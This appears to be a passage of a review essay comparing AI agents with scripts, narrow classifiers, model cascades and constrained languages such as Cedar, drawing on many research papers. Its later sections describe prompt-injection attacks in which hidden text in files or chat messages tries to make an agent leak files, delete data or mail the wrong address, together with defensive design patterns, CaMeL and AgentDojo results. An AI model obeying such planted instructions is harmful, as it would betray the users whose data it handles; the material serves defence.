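Malik argues that every promotion preserves or improves safety. All three stages keep a full record of what happened. Reproducibility rises from about 50% for agents to 90% for hybrids and 100% for scripts. To limit damage, agents rely on a person approving each change, hybrids on automatic checks of each action's format, and scripts on logic that someone can verify before it runs. Scripts have an advantage here because a reviewer can read every branch before the script touches a router, but can't read an agent's future decisions in advance.

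But a reproducible script can still be wrong. If it mistakes a faulty cable for a faulty port, it will do so on every matching incident, whereas an agent might get some of them right. The script's error is easier to diagnose, and one correction fixes all future cases, but the error repeats until somebody notices. The promotion rules do not exclude such errors, because a model can classify an incident in the same wrong way fifty times and score 100% for consistency. The generated tests come from earlier runs that the system counted as successful, so they can contain the same mistake.

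The firmware failure was easy to notice because the script stopped. If the update had swapped two columns of numbers, the script might have read the wrong one and carried on. A later paper, *From Reactive to Autonomous* (Malik, 2026), lists silent failure on unfamiliar cases as the typical weakness of rule-based automation, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that safety only rises. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes a partial defence: the platform runs health checks after each repair and automatically rolls the repair back if they fail. These checks would catch a repair that left a device broken, but they could miss an unnecessary restart of a healthy router, because the router would still be healthy afterwards.

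The production results do not show whether promotion makes repairs safer. The platform resolves over 90% of common incident categories without a person, takes unnecessary action in under 5% of cases and has caused no harm that customers could see. But Malik had already reported those figures in June, in the paper on the underlying platform, and neither paper separates scripts from agents or compares results before and after promotion. Simply comparing scripts with agents would favour the scripts, because the system promotes the most regular incidents. A fairer test would randomly assign matching incidents to the script or the agent and count the wrong repairs. Malik acknowledges that the evidence comes from one organisation, that the cost figures are not a controlled comparison, and that the system can promote a pattern too early if it has seen too few examples. The evidence supports the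 narrower claim that promotion makes a procedure easier to inspect, and that the gain in safety depends on how well someone inspects it.

### Writing the workflow once

*Agentic Compilation* (Chundru, 2026) describes a method that doesn't use recorded runs. In a single call, a model takes a cleaned-up copy of a web page and a description of the task and writes a declarative workflow, which is a structured list of the pages, buttons and fields to use. After a person reviews the workflow, a simple engine uses it to drive the browser without any model.

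In Chundru's tests, the model produced a usable workflow in 46 of 50 attempts at extracting business listings, 8 of 10 at filling in forms and 47 of 50 at identifying the technology behind a website. When the engine ran those workflows, 95% to 98% of the results were correct. Multiplying the two rates gives an overall success rate of about 90% for business listings and website technology, and 76% for forms. The paper's figure of nearly 100% reliability assumes that people repair the faulty workflows, but Chundru did not measure how often they succeed or how long it takes.

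Writing a workflow cost between $0.002 and $0.092, depending on the model. Chundru estimates that an agent processing 500 profiles would cost $150, or $15 if it reused most of its earlier computation. Both estimates are based on assumed page sizes and numbers of calls.

García-Carrasco and colleagues ran both the agent and their compiled workflows on 30 new cases in AppWorld. The workflows solved all 30 and the agent solved 29, failing once because it returned a time where the test expected no answer. The median workflow run cost 98 times less and took 0.6 seconds instead of 46. The saving per run was small because the agent cost only about a quarter of a cent per run. The savings covered the computing cost of building the workflows after 31 to 50 runs, not counting staff time.

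Most of the saving came from removing the loop in which a model reads the whole history and picks the next step. Some of the workflows still asked a small model one or two narrow questions, such as which music genre a request meant. In a further test, the researchers put those questions to a large model instead. The cost rose sevenfold but was still a twentieth of the agent's, and the success rate did not change.

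In *LLM-as-Code*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make that loop their main target. They argue that programs should control repetition, branching and order, and call a model only for reasoning or writing. Their example is a report on eight web pages. An agent might fetch one page twice, miss another or stop early, while a three-line loop in code visits each page exactly once. Small error rates also compound. A model that makes the right decision 99% of the time gets 50 in a row right only 61% of the time, if its errors are independent and uncorrected. Agents do correct some of their errors, which is one reason they could overtake fixed workflows in software repair. Qi and colleagues accept that an agent may be better for open-ended exploration. Their own design is also looser than a fixed workflow, because a model can trigger further functions during the run, within limits set by code.

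The researchers tested the idea on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop software. Their system used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and solved 86.8% of tasks in at most 15 steps. On the public leaderboard, the same model scored 72.1% and the best system they listed scored 80.4%, with up to 100 steps each. These totals are not comparable, because the 86.8% covers only three categories of task and the other totals do not fit the same weighting of those three. But the new system also beat the same model's leaderboard score within each category, by 93.5% to 78.5% on browser tasks, 80.0% to 60.2% on tasks that span several applications, and 100% to 91.7% on operating-system tasks. The researchers did not report results for a version of their system in which the model controlled the loop, so other differences in the software may explain part of the gain.

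### How scripts decay

A correct script can become wrong when its inputs change, even if nobody edits it. People have dealt with this longest in robotic process automation, where software repeats a person's clicks and keystrokes in office programs. According to *UFO2* (2025), moving a button or renaming a menu can break such a script without warning. Software testers also use scripts that click through an interface. In *Visual GUI testing in practice* (2020), 17% to 20% of test scripts needed repair after an update to one program, compared with 48% to 59% in an earlier study of another program. Two programs are too few to establish a general rate, but they show that one update can break many scripts at once. Chundru expects major redesigns of business websites only once or twice a year and calls the cost of rewriting workflows negligible, but offers no data on either.

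The obvious signs of changed inputs are more errors and more cases passed to staff. Other failures raise no error and show up only in the results. Suppose the shop's order system switches from writing the day first to writing the month first. The script reads a purchase on 3 April as 4 March and, a week later, refuses a valid refund for being too old. Purchases made after the twelfth of a month cause an error, because there is no thirteenth month, but many of the others are misread without one. Refusals would jump on a single day, and clerks would reverse more of them. *Towards Discovering Erratic Behavior in Robotic Process Automation with Statistical Process Control* (2023) proposes tracking how much a script's runs vary, but notes that scripts that work correctly can vary too, so a change is only a reason to check the script.

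Checks inside the script help with some changes. Li's system confirms that the screen looks as expected before each action and hands the task back to the agent if it does not. Such a check would detect a missing button but not a reversed date. Even with these checks, successful replays in Li's tests ran 8.5 to 13 times faster than the agent.

Scripts also become harder to maintain as people add exceptions, like the gift-card and Christmas rules in the shop's refund script. The same can happen to a whole collection of scripts. Malik uses the term "script sprawl" for an organisation having thousands of overlapping scripts that are poorly tested and have no clear owner. Automatic promotion could make this worse, since it makes scripts easier to create but no easier to maintain. The warning signs are two scripts that handle the same case differently, settings that nobody dares to delete, small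 changes that break something unrelated, and a team that spends more time on repairs than on new automation. The 2023 paper on erratic behaviour describes the last of these as very common in robotic process automation, but it relies on earlier publications and gives no figure. If most new exceptions concern the meaning of a message, the task probably belongs back in the hybrid stage, where one call to a model can replace dozens of rules.

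The third kind of decay is in the skills of the staff. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) studies a company whose accountants had relied for years on software that automated one of their processes. When the company replaced it with a less automated product, the accountants could no longer carry out the process. The researchers trace a gradual loss of skill in which people who trusted the software paid less attention to what it was doing, practised less and checked its output less carefully. One accountant explained that with automation "you don't really start to contemplate the deep origin of things". Staff and managers may not notice the loss while the software works. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes a firm where the loss surfaced only after managers discontinued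 the software that handled its fixed assets.

These are case studies and cannot show how common the problem is. Agents can erode skills too, so skill loss is not a reason to prefer them to scripts. A script at least leaves a written procedure, though it may record what to do but not why. Skill loss matters most for the safeguards in Malik's scheme, because a person who no longer understands the work cannot properly review a script before promotion or take over when it fails. Signs of skill loss include reviewers who approve everything, staff who cannot explain why the script refused a case, and a task that nobody has done by hand for a year. The shop could have its clerks decide twenty randomly chosen refund requests each month without seeing the script's answers. This would keep their skills in use, and disagreements with the script would point to errors its own checks had missed.

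## Using a narrow model instead of a general one

A fixed script works only where someone can state the rule. Nobody can list every phrase a customer might use to report a damaged parcel, but a classifier can learn to recognize these reports from a shop's old correspondence. The shop doesn't need a general model for such a task if it can fix the form of the answer in advance and has enough past cases with known answers.

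Several common kinds of work fit this description. Classification gives each item one label from a fixed list. Extraction copies specified details, such as an order number, from a text. Ranking puts cases in order, for instance by how soon a clerk should see them. Forecasting on tables uses rows of past records to predict a figure, such as next week's returns. Anomaly detection picks out records that look unlike the rest, such as a customer with nine refund claims in a month. It can work without labelled examples of fraud, though someone has to check what it flags.

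### What each kind of model can do

A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about a record and makes a prediction at the end of each path. A rule list does the same with "if" and "else if". A clerk can check a short tree or list by hand, but neither type of model can process free text, and both need many branches to follow a gradual trend. Additive models calculate a separate contribution from each feature and add them up, so a reader can see how each feature affected the prediction. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy where features matter mainly in combination.

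Gradient-boosted trees combine many small trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. They generally predict better from tables than ordinary neural networks do, but nobody can follow hundreds of trees at once. CatBoost, a widely used version, performs very well without tuning, according to *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026). Newer alternatives are models pretrained on billions of table rows. *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that one such model beat the best earlier results on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets. These models work on many tables, but they can only predict a column.

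For text, a deployer can fine-tune a small language model by training it further on examples of the task. BERT and similar models output a label and cannot write a reply. Small generative models can write replies and call tools, so they are more flexible, but their output is harder to check.

The best method is hard to predict. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 methods that people can inspect on 216 tabular datasets. An additive model built from boosted trees and a method that searches for formulas usually predicted numbers best. No method was consistently best at sorting records into two classes, and the properties of a dataset did not reliably predict which one would do best. A deployer with a classification task therefore has to try several methods.

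### Narrow and general models on the same tasks

*Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compares three narrow models, BERT and its relatives RoBERTa and DistilBERT, with two general models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The narrow models learned from labelled examples, while the general models received the list of labels in a prompt, sometimes with a few examples. The F1 score, out of 100, combines how often a model is right when it uses a label with what share of that label's true cases it finds.

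| Dataset | Best narrow F1 | Best general F1 | Narrow models, cost per million requests | General models, cost per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews, 2 labels) | 94.8 | 96.5 | $12–33 | $843–2,120 |
| SST-2 (short phrases, 2 labels) | 94.4 | 94.4 | $5–8 | $192–600 |
| AG News (news topics, 4 labels) | 94.6 | 91.4 | $6–10 | $276–1,272 |
| DBPedia (subject categories, 14 labels) | 99.4 | 98.8 | $7–11 | $463–2,702 |

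The general models classified film reviews more accurately than the narrow ones. Valdes Gonzalez still prefers the narrow models for this task because they are cheaper and faster, but whether that is the better choice depends on what a mistake costs. Claude without examples made about 16 fewer mistakes per 1,000 reviews than RoBERTa and cost about $1,142 more per million reviews, so each avoided mistake cost about 7 cents. At those rates, a shop with 300 messages a day would pay roughly $130 a year for Claude and $4 for RoBERTa. That saving would not pay for labelling the training data, since the narrow models learned from 25,000 labelled reviews. A company that classifies a hundred million messages a year would save about $114,000. The small saving at low volumes helps explain why most of the production teams interviewed in 2025 used frontier models.

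Public test sets may also favour general models, because their training data can include those tests. *LLMs or Naive Bayes?* (2026) therefore used a less familiar task, labelling financial news as bullish, bearish or neutral. Naive Bayes, an old method based on how often each word appears under each label, was right 81.7% of the time. A general model with 27 billion parameters scored 73.0% without examples, and one with 397 billion scored 63.6%.

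General models have a clearer advantage on inputs that nobody planned for. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (2026) compared Claude with a fine-tuned RoBERTa at working out what users of an automated assistant want. The test set, CLINC150, includes some requests that the assistant can't handle. Claude recognised 85.6% of these and RoBERTa 58.1%, although the two were about equally accurate on ordinary requests. In the shop, a customer might report that a kettle gave someone an electric shock. None of the six labels fits, and a classifier that misses this might file the message under "exchange".

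New labels were an even bigger problem. RoBERTa scored 96.8% on the app it was trained for but 0% on a second app with different labels, because it can only output labels it was trained on. Claude scored about 94% on both when given each app's list of labels. Whenever the shop added a category, it would need to collect examples and retrain the narrow model.

### Small language models inside agents

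An agent may call its model dozens of times during one task, and many of those calls are simple. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues, 2025) argues that small models can handle most of them. It defines a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and responds fast enough for one user, which in 2025 meant most models below 10 billion parameters.

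Their main argument is that an agent's prompts and tools confine a general model to a small part of what it can do, so a small model fine-tuned for that part should be enough. Training the model on a single output format should also reduce formatting errors, which matter because code has to read the output. Serving a model with 7 billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less than serving one with 70 to 175 billion. The agent's own logs can supply the 10,000 to 100,000 examples that fine-tuning typically needs. Large models would still be used for open conversation and difficult reasoning.

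One objection to narrow models is that a larger model of the same generation understands language better, however narrow the task. Belcak and colleagues reply that fine-tuning and extra computing time per answer can close the gap, and that agents break complex problems into simple steps anyway. They concede that it is still an open question whether narrow models cost less, because a large provider can keep its servers busy while a company's own specialised model sits idle.

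The paper estimates that small models could handle 60% of the model calls in MetaGPT, 40% in Open Operator and 70% in Cradle. These estimates come from examining how the three open-source agents use their models, and the paper reports no experiment in which small models replaced large ones. It gives a contact address at NVIDIA and cites NVIDIA's small models and software among its evidence, although it states that the views are the authors' own. NVIDIA sells chips for running models of every size, so its commercial interest does not clearly favour small ones, but independent measurements should carry more weight.

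*Small Language Models for Efficient Agentic Tool Calling* (Jhandi, Kazi and colleagues, 2025) offers weak evidence for narrow models, though its main result looks striking. At Amazon Web Services, the team fine-tuned a model with only 350 million parameters that passed 77.55% of the tasks in ToolBench, a test of calling online services, while a ChatGPT baseline passed 26%. But the small model had trained on ToolBench data and learned its answer format, the baselines were several years old, and ChatGPT graded the answers without running the calls. Jhandi and colleagues acknowledge that the result may not carry over to other tools.

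*Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Mellon University study, tested models on seven business tasks, such as approving budgets and auditing attendance. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a frontier model, averaged 89.7% at $1.74 per case. In the same set-up, Gemma 4, which has 26 billion parameters with about 4 billion active at a time, averaged 31.4%. The researchers then had Gemini rewrite the surrounding program to suit the smaller model. For budget approvals, Gemini added a step-by-step plan, removed unneeded tools and blocked repeated messages. Gemma's average across the tasks rose to 80.2%, at 7 cents per case.

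That supports using small models for routine work, with some qualifications. Much of the improvement came from moving decisions out of the model and into instructions and code, which brings the system closer to a workflow. The models that did well had 26 and 30 billion parameters in total. The only model below 10 billion, Ministral 3, averaged 25.0% after the same treatment and solved nothing on two tasks. Increasing the number of different procedures within a task lowered average accuracy from 89.1% to 68.0%. The comparison also did not give the frontier model a tailored program, which might have improved its results.

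Small models are much further behind on open-ended work. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) reports that the best frontier systems solved 87.4% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, where an agent operates a computer by typing commands, while the strongest small model solved 28.8%. On an easier benchmark, the small model Tmax-9B solved 55.1% of tasks at the first attempt, and the much larger GLM-5.2 solved 72.8%. With 32 attempts at each task, Tmax-9B solved 84.0% of tasks at least once and GLM-5.2 solved 92.0%. Extra attempts help only if something can identify the successful one, and the small models were also worse at that.

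One compromise is to split a task between a large model and a small one. In *Should SLMs be in the Driver's Seat?* (2026), a large model writes a program, and a small local model answers narrow questions that come up as the program runs. Using the large model for everything was somewhat more successful, but it then had to process every token. The evidence so far supports Belcak and colleagues on repetitive calls whose results code can check, but goes against them where the model has to plan or to judge its own work.

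### Rudin's case for models people can read

Some narrow models are simple enough for a person to follow the whole calculation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that courts, hospitals and lenders should use such models wherever they perform as well as a *black box*, a model that people can't understand because it is too complicated or its owner keeps it secret.

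Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, and which needs more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin compared it with a rule list that the learning algorithm CORELS had produced from records in Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. COMPAS and the rule list had similar rates of false positives and false negatives.

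CORELS finds the list that minimises

share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, a rule has to remove at least one percentage point of error to earn its place. A short list also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, a form with 130 entries contains at least one error with probability 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%.

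Rudin argued that when data come in tables with meaningful columns, the difference in accuracy between simple and complex models is often insignificant, and being able to read the model helps people find faults in the data. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York, different algorithms came within 1% of one another on a fixed dataset, and the real gains came from correcting the data after reading the results. She also distrusted separate explanations of black-box models, because an explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong about the other 10%, and a user can't tell which cases those are.

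*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), which she later wrote with colleagues, gives a theoretical reason. For noisy outcomes such as rearrest, many different models predict about equally well, and a large collection of good models is likely to include a simple one. In another example, on credit risk, Rudin's slides on the Philadelphia Fed's website list 73.8% accuracy for an interpretable model and 73% for the most accurate black box.

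As Rudin acknowledges, the COMPAS example does not compare simple rules with a powerful learned model. Experts designed COMPAS from surveys, and it would probably be readable if its owner published it. The example does show that secrecy and 130 questions added no accuracy. For evidence on learned models, Rudin relies on other studies of recidivism, in which standard and interpretable learning methods were about equally accurate.

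In *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023) object that her argument does not extend to every domain. Researchers spent decades designing features by hand for images and language, and deep learning then far outperformed those features. Crook and colleagues infer that some useful patterns are too complex for a simple model to capture. They also defend explanations of black-box models. Some explanation methods pass tests of whether they reflect what the model computes, and even an incomplete explanation can reveal that a model relies on something irrelevant.

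Another reply is that simple models may not be easier to explain. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of public-policy decisions that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, but also found that interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain.

Results on tables depend heavily on the dataset. In *XNNTab* (2025), which reports F1 scores from 0 to 1, boosted trees beat an ordinary decision tree by 0.815 to 0.787 on one dataset and by 0.638 to 0.448 on another. Rudin had already called comparisons with old tree algorithms unfair. A newer model designed to be interpretable reached 0.634 on the second dataset, but trailed boosted trees by 0.878 to 0.942 on a third. For the shop, Rudin's argument applies to a table of orders and past claims, where a rule list is worth trying before anything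 more complex, but it is much weaker for customers' e-mails.

Rudin proposed forbidding black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. As a milder alternative, she proposed requiring sellers to report how well interpretable methods perform on the same task. A deployer can adopt the milder rule without waiting for a law, though this takes some analysts' time.

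### Routing and cascades

A deployer can also use both kinds of model. A *router* looks at each case and selects one model before either runs. In a *cascade*, the cheaper model runs first, and cases where its confidence is below a threshold go to the more expensive one. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) points out that the cost of a case in a cascade includes the cost of every model that ran on it.

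Suppose the shop receives 1,000 messages, 200 of which are hard. Its narrow model costs 1 unit per message and mislabels 100 messages, including 80 of the hard ones. A general model costs 50 units per message and mislabels 40, including 20 of the hard ones.

| Arrangement | Messages passed on | Narrow model's errors that remain | General model's errors | Total errors | Cost in units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
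| General model alone | – | – | 40 | 40 | 50,000 |
| Cascade that passes on the 200 hard messages | 200 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 11,000 |
| Cascade with confidence unrelated to errors | 200 | 80 | 8 | 88 | 11,000 |
| Cascade with an overconfident narrow model | 20 | 90 | 2 | 92 | 2,000 |

The first cascade matches the general model's accuracy at 22% of the cost. The second costs the same as the first but makes more than twice as many errors, because it passes messages to the general model more or less at random. The overconfident cascade makes the most errors but costs the least, so a manager who looked only at spending would think it the best of the three.

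Confidence therefore has to separate right answers from wrong ones. A model is *calibrated* if about 80% of its answers at 80% confidence are right, and likewise at other levels. Calibration alone isn't enough for a cascade. A model that is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence on every message is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to choose which messages to pass on.

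Small models often estimate their own accuracy poorly. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) describes one with 0.6 billion parameters that reported a confidence of 1.0 while failing nearly half the time. A version trained differently was about 58% accurate but reported an average confidence of roughly 0.3. In a cascade, that underconfidence would waste money rather than let errors through. Suvarna and colleagues asked models to predict their chances of success before starting a task. On the easier benchmark, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, while two small models, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, overestimated theirs by 22 and 38.

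Adjusting the small model's confidence scores against cases with known answers can help decide which cases it should keep. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) built cascades from Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. When the small model kept the same share of cases, adjusted scores gave better accuracy than raw ones on all five datasets. *Conformal Cascade* (2026) replaces the confidence threshold with a list of answers that remain plausible at an error rate the user sets. The small model's answer stands only if the list contains a single entry. The guarantee on that error rate assumes that new cases resemble those used for the adjustment.

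Another signal is whether the small model gives the same answer when asked the same question several times. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) notes that every repetition adds to the cascade's cost. Ten answers per message would raise the cost of the shop's first cascade from 11,000 units to 20,000. Earlier work cited in the paper found this signal less reliable for short factual questions.

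Savings can still be large. *From Deferral to Learning* (2025) cites a method that cut use of the strongest model by up to 82.5%. But *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (2026) describes the reliability of confidence scores on changed inputs as largely unexplored, and a deployer needs the scores most when inputs change. *Forced Deferral* (2026) shows that an attacker can also lower the cheap model's confidence, which pushes more cases to the expensive model and raises the operator's bill.

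### Whether a narrow model is safer

The safety argument for a narrow model is strongest where the model limits what an attacker can gain. A hidden instruction in an e-mail can at most make the shop's classifier choose the wrong label, so the damage depends on what that label triggers. Sending a message to the wrong clerk wastes a few minutes, but the shop loses money whenever a wrong label triggers a payment.

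However, it may be easier to make a narrow model choose the wrong label. A narrow model can learn a shortcut that works on its training data and fails elsewhere. Rudin describes a neural network for reading X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of machine and not the patient's condition. New equipment could make such a model much less accurate. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) found a similar weakness in specialised filters for harmful requests, which often reacted to surface patterns and did worse overall than general models prompted to do the same job.

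Narrow models can also fail without any sign of trouble. Unlike a script, which often stops when a format changes, a classifier always returns a label. *Polysemantic Dropout* (2025) tested language models specialised in medicine on questions outside their field. One built for mental health connected most of its answers to mental health, and one built for eye care mostly made things up. In *Classifying Unreliable Narrators with Large Language Models* (2025), smaller fine-tuned models did well on fiction, which they were trained on, but much worse on other kinds of text, which larger models handled better.

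A deployer can reduce this risk by adding a "none of these" label, training the model on real examples of it and sending messages that get this label to a person. The clerks' monthly check of randomly chosen cases should include messages that the model handled with high confidence, because a cascade never passes those on. If the model normally mislabels 2% of them, a sample of 100 will contain about two errors. Ten errors in a later sample would be strong evidence that the messages had changed, even if the model's reported confidence stayed the same.

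## Making the model write in a constrained language

General models usually handle unexpected messages better than narrow ones, but they can also do more damage. A deployer can keep this advantage and limit the damage by requiring the model to write its answer in a constrained language. The model can still reason freely about a complaint, for example, but its answer takes effect only if it is a valid program in that language.

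Such a language, like the shop's four refund commands, makes some harmful actions impossible to write. Others can still be written, but a checker can find them before the program runs. If the refund language has no loops, the checker can add up a program's refunds and reject the program if they exceed $300. In ordinary Python, the total might depend on a loop whose length nobody can predict, so the shop would learn the total only after the refunds had been paid.

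### From output formats to restricted interpreters

Constrained languages differ in how much they let the model express. An *output schema*, a template that the model's answer must fit, is among the least expressive. The shop's schema might require an eight-digit order number, an amount and one of four actions, and ordinary code would reject anything else. A schema with a free-text field gives less protection, because the field can carry a false promise to a customer or an instruction to the next model that reads it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) suggests restricting a model that has read untrusted text to answers such as a number or a yes or no, which leave no room for an instruction.

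The model can look things up by filling in the blanks of a prewritten database query. Letting it write whole queries in SQL, the standard database language, is far more flexible. A read-only account stops those queries from changing anything, though they can still read whatever the account can.

Each row of a *decision table* gives a combination of conditions and its result, such as a refund for an undamaged item returned within thirty days. DMN (Decision Model and Notation) is a standard for writing these tables. When the conditions are simple, software can find combinations that no row covers and rows that contradict each other. The model can extract the facts from an e-mail, and the table can then determine the result. Porcelli (2026), in *Decision Models in Agentic Architectures*, recommends combining DMN with language models for high-stakes business decisions, so that business managers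 own the rules and auditors can follow them.

Policy languages such as Cedar, from Amazon Web Services, express rules about who may do what. They can describe more situations than a simple table but can't express arbitrary computation.

eBPF is closer to ordinary programming. It lets people load small programs into the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for jobs such as monitoring network traffic. Before a program runs, a verifier examines the paths through it and rejects it unless it can show that the program will finish and use only permitted memory. The verifier therefore turns away some safe programs, and bugs in it have let unsafe ones through.

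A *restricted interpreter* runs a general language such as Python without the features that make programs hard to check. It carries out every tool call itself, so it can inspect each one. It gives the model more freedom than the other options, but a deployer can usually prove less about a program before it runs.

### One approval rule in Cedar and in Python

Suppose the shop's refunds team may refund an order up to its price, but any refund above $200 needs a manager's approval. In Cedar, the rule could look like this:

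```
permit (principal in Team::"refunds", action == Action::"Refund", resource)
when { resource is Order && context.amount <= resource.price };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"Refund", resource)
when { context.amount > 200 && !context.managerApproved };
```

A Python version could be:

```
def may_refund(user, order, amount, manager_approved):
    if amount > 200 and not manager_approved:
        return False
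    return "refunds" in user.teams and amount <= order.price
```

The Python and Cedar versions make the same decisions. Suppose a colleague wants the system to approve refunds for premium customers automatically. In Python, a new first line that returns `True` for premium customers would let a $900 refund through without a manager. A new `permit` rule in Cedar can't do this, because a `forbid` rule always overrides a `permit` rule. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) proved this property in *Cedar* using Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and also proved that Cedar refuses any request that no policy permits.

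Software can also compare two whole sets of Cedar rules. To check whether the old rules P and the new rules Q always agree, Cedar's tools look for a request r where

P(r) ≠ Q(r)

The tools translate this into a logical formula for a solver, which either finds such a request or shows that none exists. Cutler and colleagues give the example of a to-do list application in which interns may not create lists. When a developer merged that ban into a more general rule, the solver found an intern who could no longer view his own lists. In their experiments, translating and solving such a question took 75.1 milliseconds on average. The shop could check in the same way whether any refund above $200 gets through without approval.

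A tool could probably answer these questions about the four lines of Python too, but no tool can answer them for every Python function the team might write, because Python code can loop without limit, read the clock or call another service before it returns `True`. Cedar policies have no general loops and can't change anything, so every evaluation finishes and software can analyse any valid policy.

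Cedar gives up expressive power for this. In the version that Cutler and colleagues describe, a policy can multiply a number only by a constant, so it can't multiply an item's price by the quantity ordered. Cedar also evaluates one request at a time, so a limit of three refunds per customer per month would work only if the shop's own code counted the earlier refunds and supplied the total.

A rule that passes the analysis can still fail if the shop supplies the wrong data. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), Cedar ignores a policy that produces an error. If the shop's software omitted the `managerApproved` field, the ban on large refunds would produce an error, and Cedar could permit a $900 refund. Cedar's validator catches policies that rely on fields that may be missing, but only if the shop describes its data accurately.

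### Language-theoretic security

Cedar's designers limited the language so that software could analyse its policies. *Language-theoretic security* applies similar reasoning to the data that programs accept. In *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011) treat each input format as a language, and the code that processes the input as a machine that recognises that language. An attacker who sends crafted input is in effect programming this machine, and a more expressive format gives the attacker more computational power to use. Sassaman and colleagues conclude that "computational power is privilege" and that designers should grant as little of it as possible, citing the 2006 rule of least power.

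A developer should define valid inputs with a formal grammar, keep the grammar as simple as the job allows, and check each input against it with a proper parser. A simple pattern is enough for an order number, while nested data needs a stronger parser. If a format can express arbitrary computation, no checker can recognise the valid inputs in every case, and more testing won't fix that.

Sassaman and colleagues also require all programs that handle a message to interpret it the same way. If the shop's checker reads "1.500" as $1.50 and its payment system reads it as $1,500, the check is useless. For sufficiently complex formats, no general method can confirm that two parsers agree.

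*The Tower of Babel*, the home page of the LANGSEC movement, calls this approach the only path to trustworthy software that takes untrusted input. An agent that reads e-mail falls well short of that standard, because no grammar separates acceptable English messages from attacks. A constrained language applies the strict check to the model's output instead. The check can confirm that a refund command is well formed and within limits, but not that the customer deserves the refund.

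### Six patterns against prompt injection

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues applied the idea of deliberate restriction to whole agents. Their guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action. They describe six designs that follow it to different degrees:

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|
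| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Get the model to pick the wrong action, if the attacker writes the request |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes the list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Change what those calls contain, such as the text of an e-mail |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Get the attacker's own document misjudged |
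| Dual LLM | One model uses tools but never reads untrusted text; another reads it but has no tools | Change the values that the second model extracts |
| Code then execute | The model writes a full program before it reads outside data | Change the values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's message before the model writes its reply | Influence the look-up that came before the deletion |

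In one example of the map-reduce pattern, an agent finds this month's invoices and e-mails them to the accounts department. Without the pattern, the agent might follow an instruction hidden in one file and send other files to an attacker. With it, a separate model reads each file and reports only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can still get a malicious file sent to the accounts department, but could have done that anyway by submitting a fake invoice.

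Each pattern prevents the agent from doing some kinds of task. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this because they think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees as long as both the agents and their defences depend on current language models. They apply the patterns to ten cases, including a customer service chatbot and a software engineering agent, but these are design exercises rather than measurements.

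### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, follows the code-then-execute pattern. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, illustrate it with a short plan for telling Bob about a meeting when his address is somewhere in a chat channel:

1. A *privileged* model sees the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no outside data. It writes the whole plan in restricted Python: read the channel, find Bob's address in the messages, and send him the time of the meeting.
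2. An interpreter runs the plan. It reads the channel and stores the messages in a variable whose contents the privileged model never sees.
3. A *quarantined* model, which has no tools, reads the messages and returns only an e-mail address.
4. The interpreter labels the address with where it came from and who may read it. Before sending anything, it runs a policy that uses these labels to allow or refuse the call.

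A message in the channel might contain an order to delete the user's files. The plan has no such step and the quarantined model has no tool for it, so the order has no effect. The message could still trick the quarantined model into returning the attacker's address instead of Bob's. To stop that, CaMeL needs a policy such as refusing to send messages to an address taken from untrusted text, though here that policy would also block Bob's real address.

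AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated e-mail, chat, banking and travel tools, tests such systems on 97 ordinary tasks and on versions with planted injections. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, list results for GPT-4o:

| Defence | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
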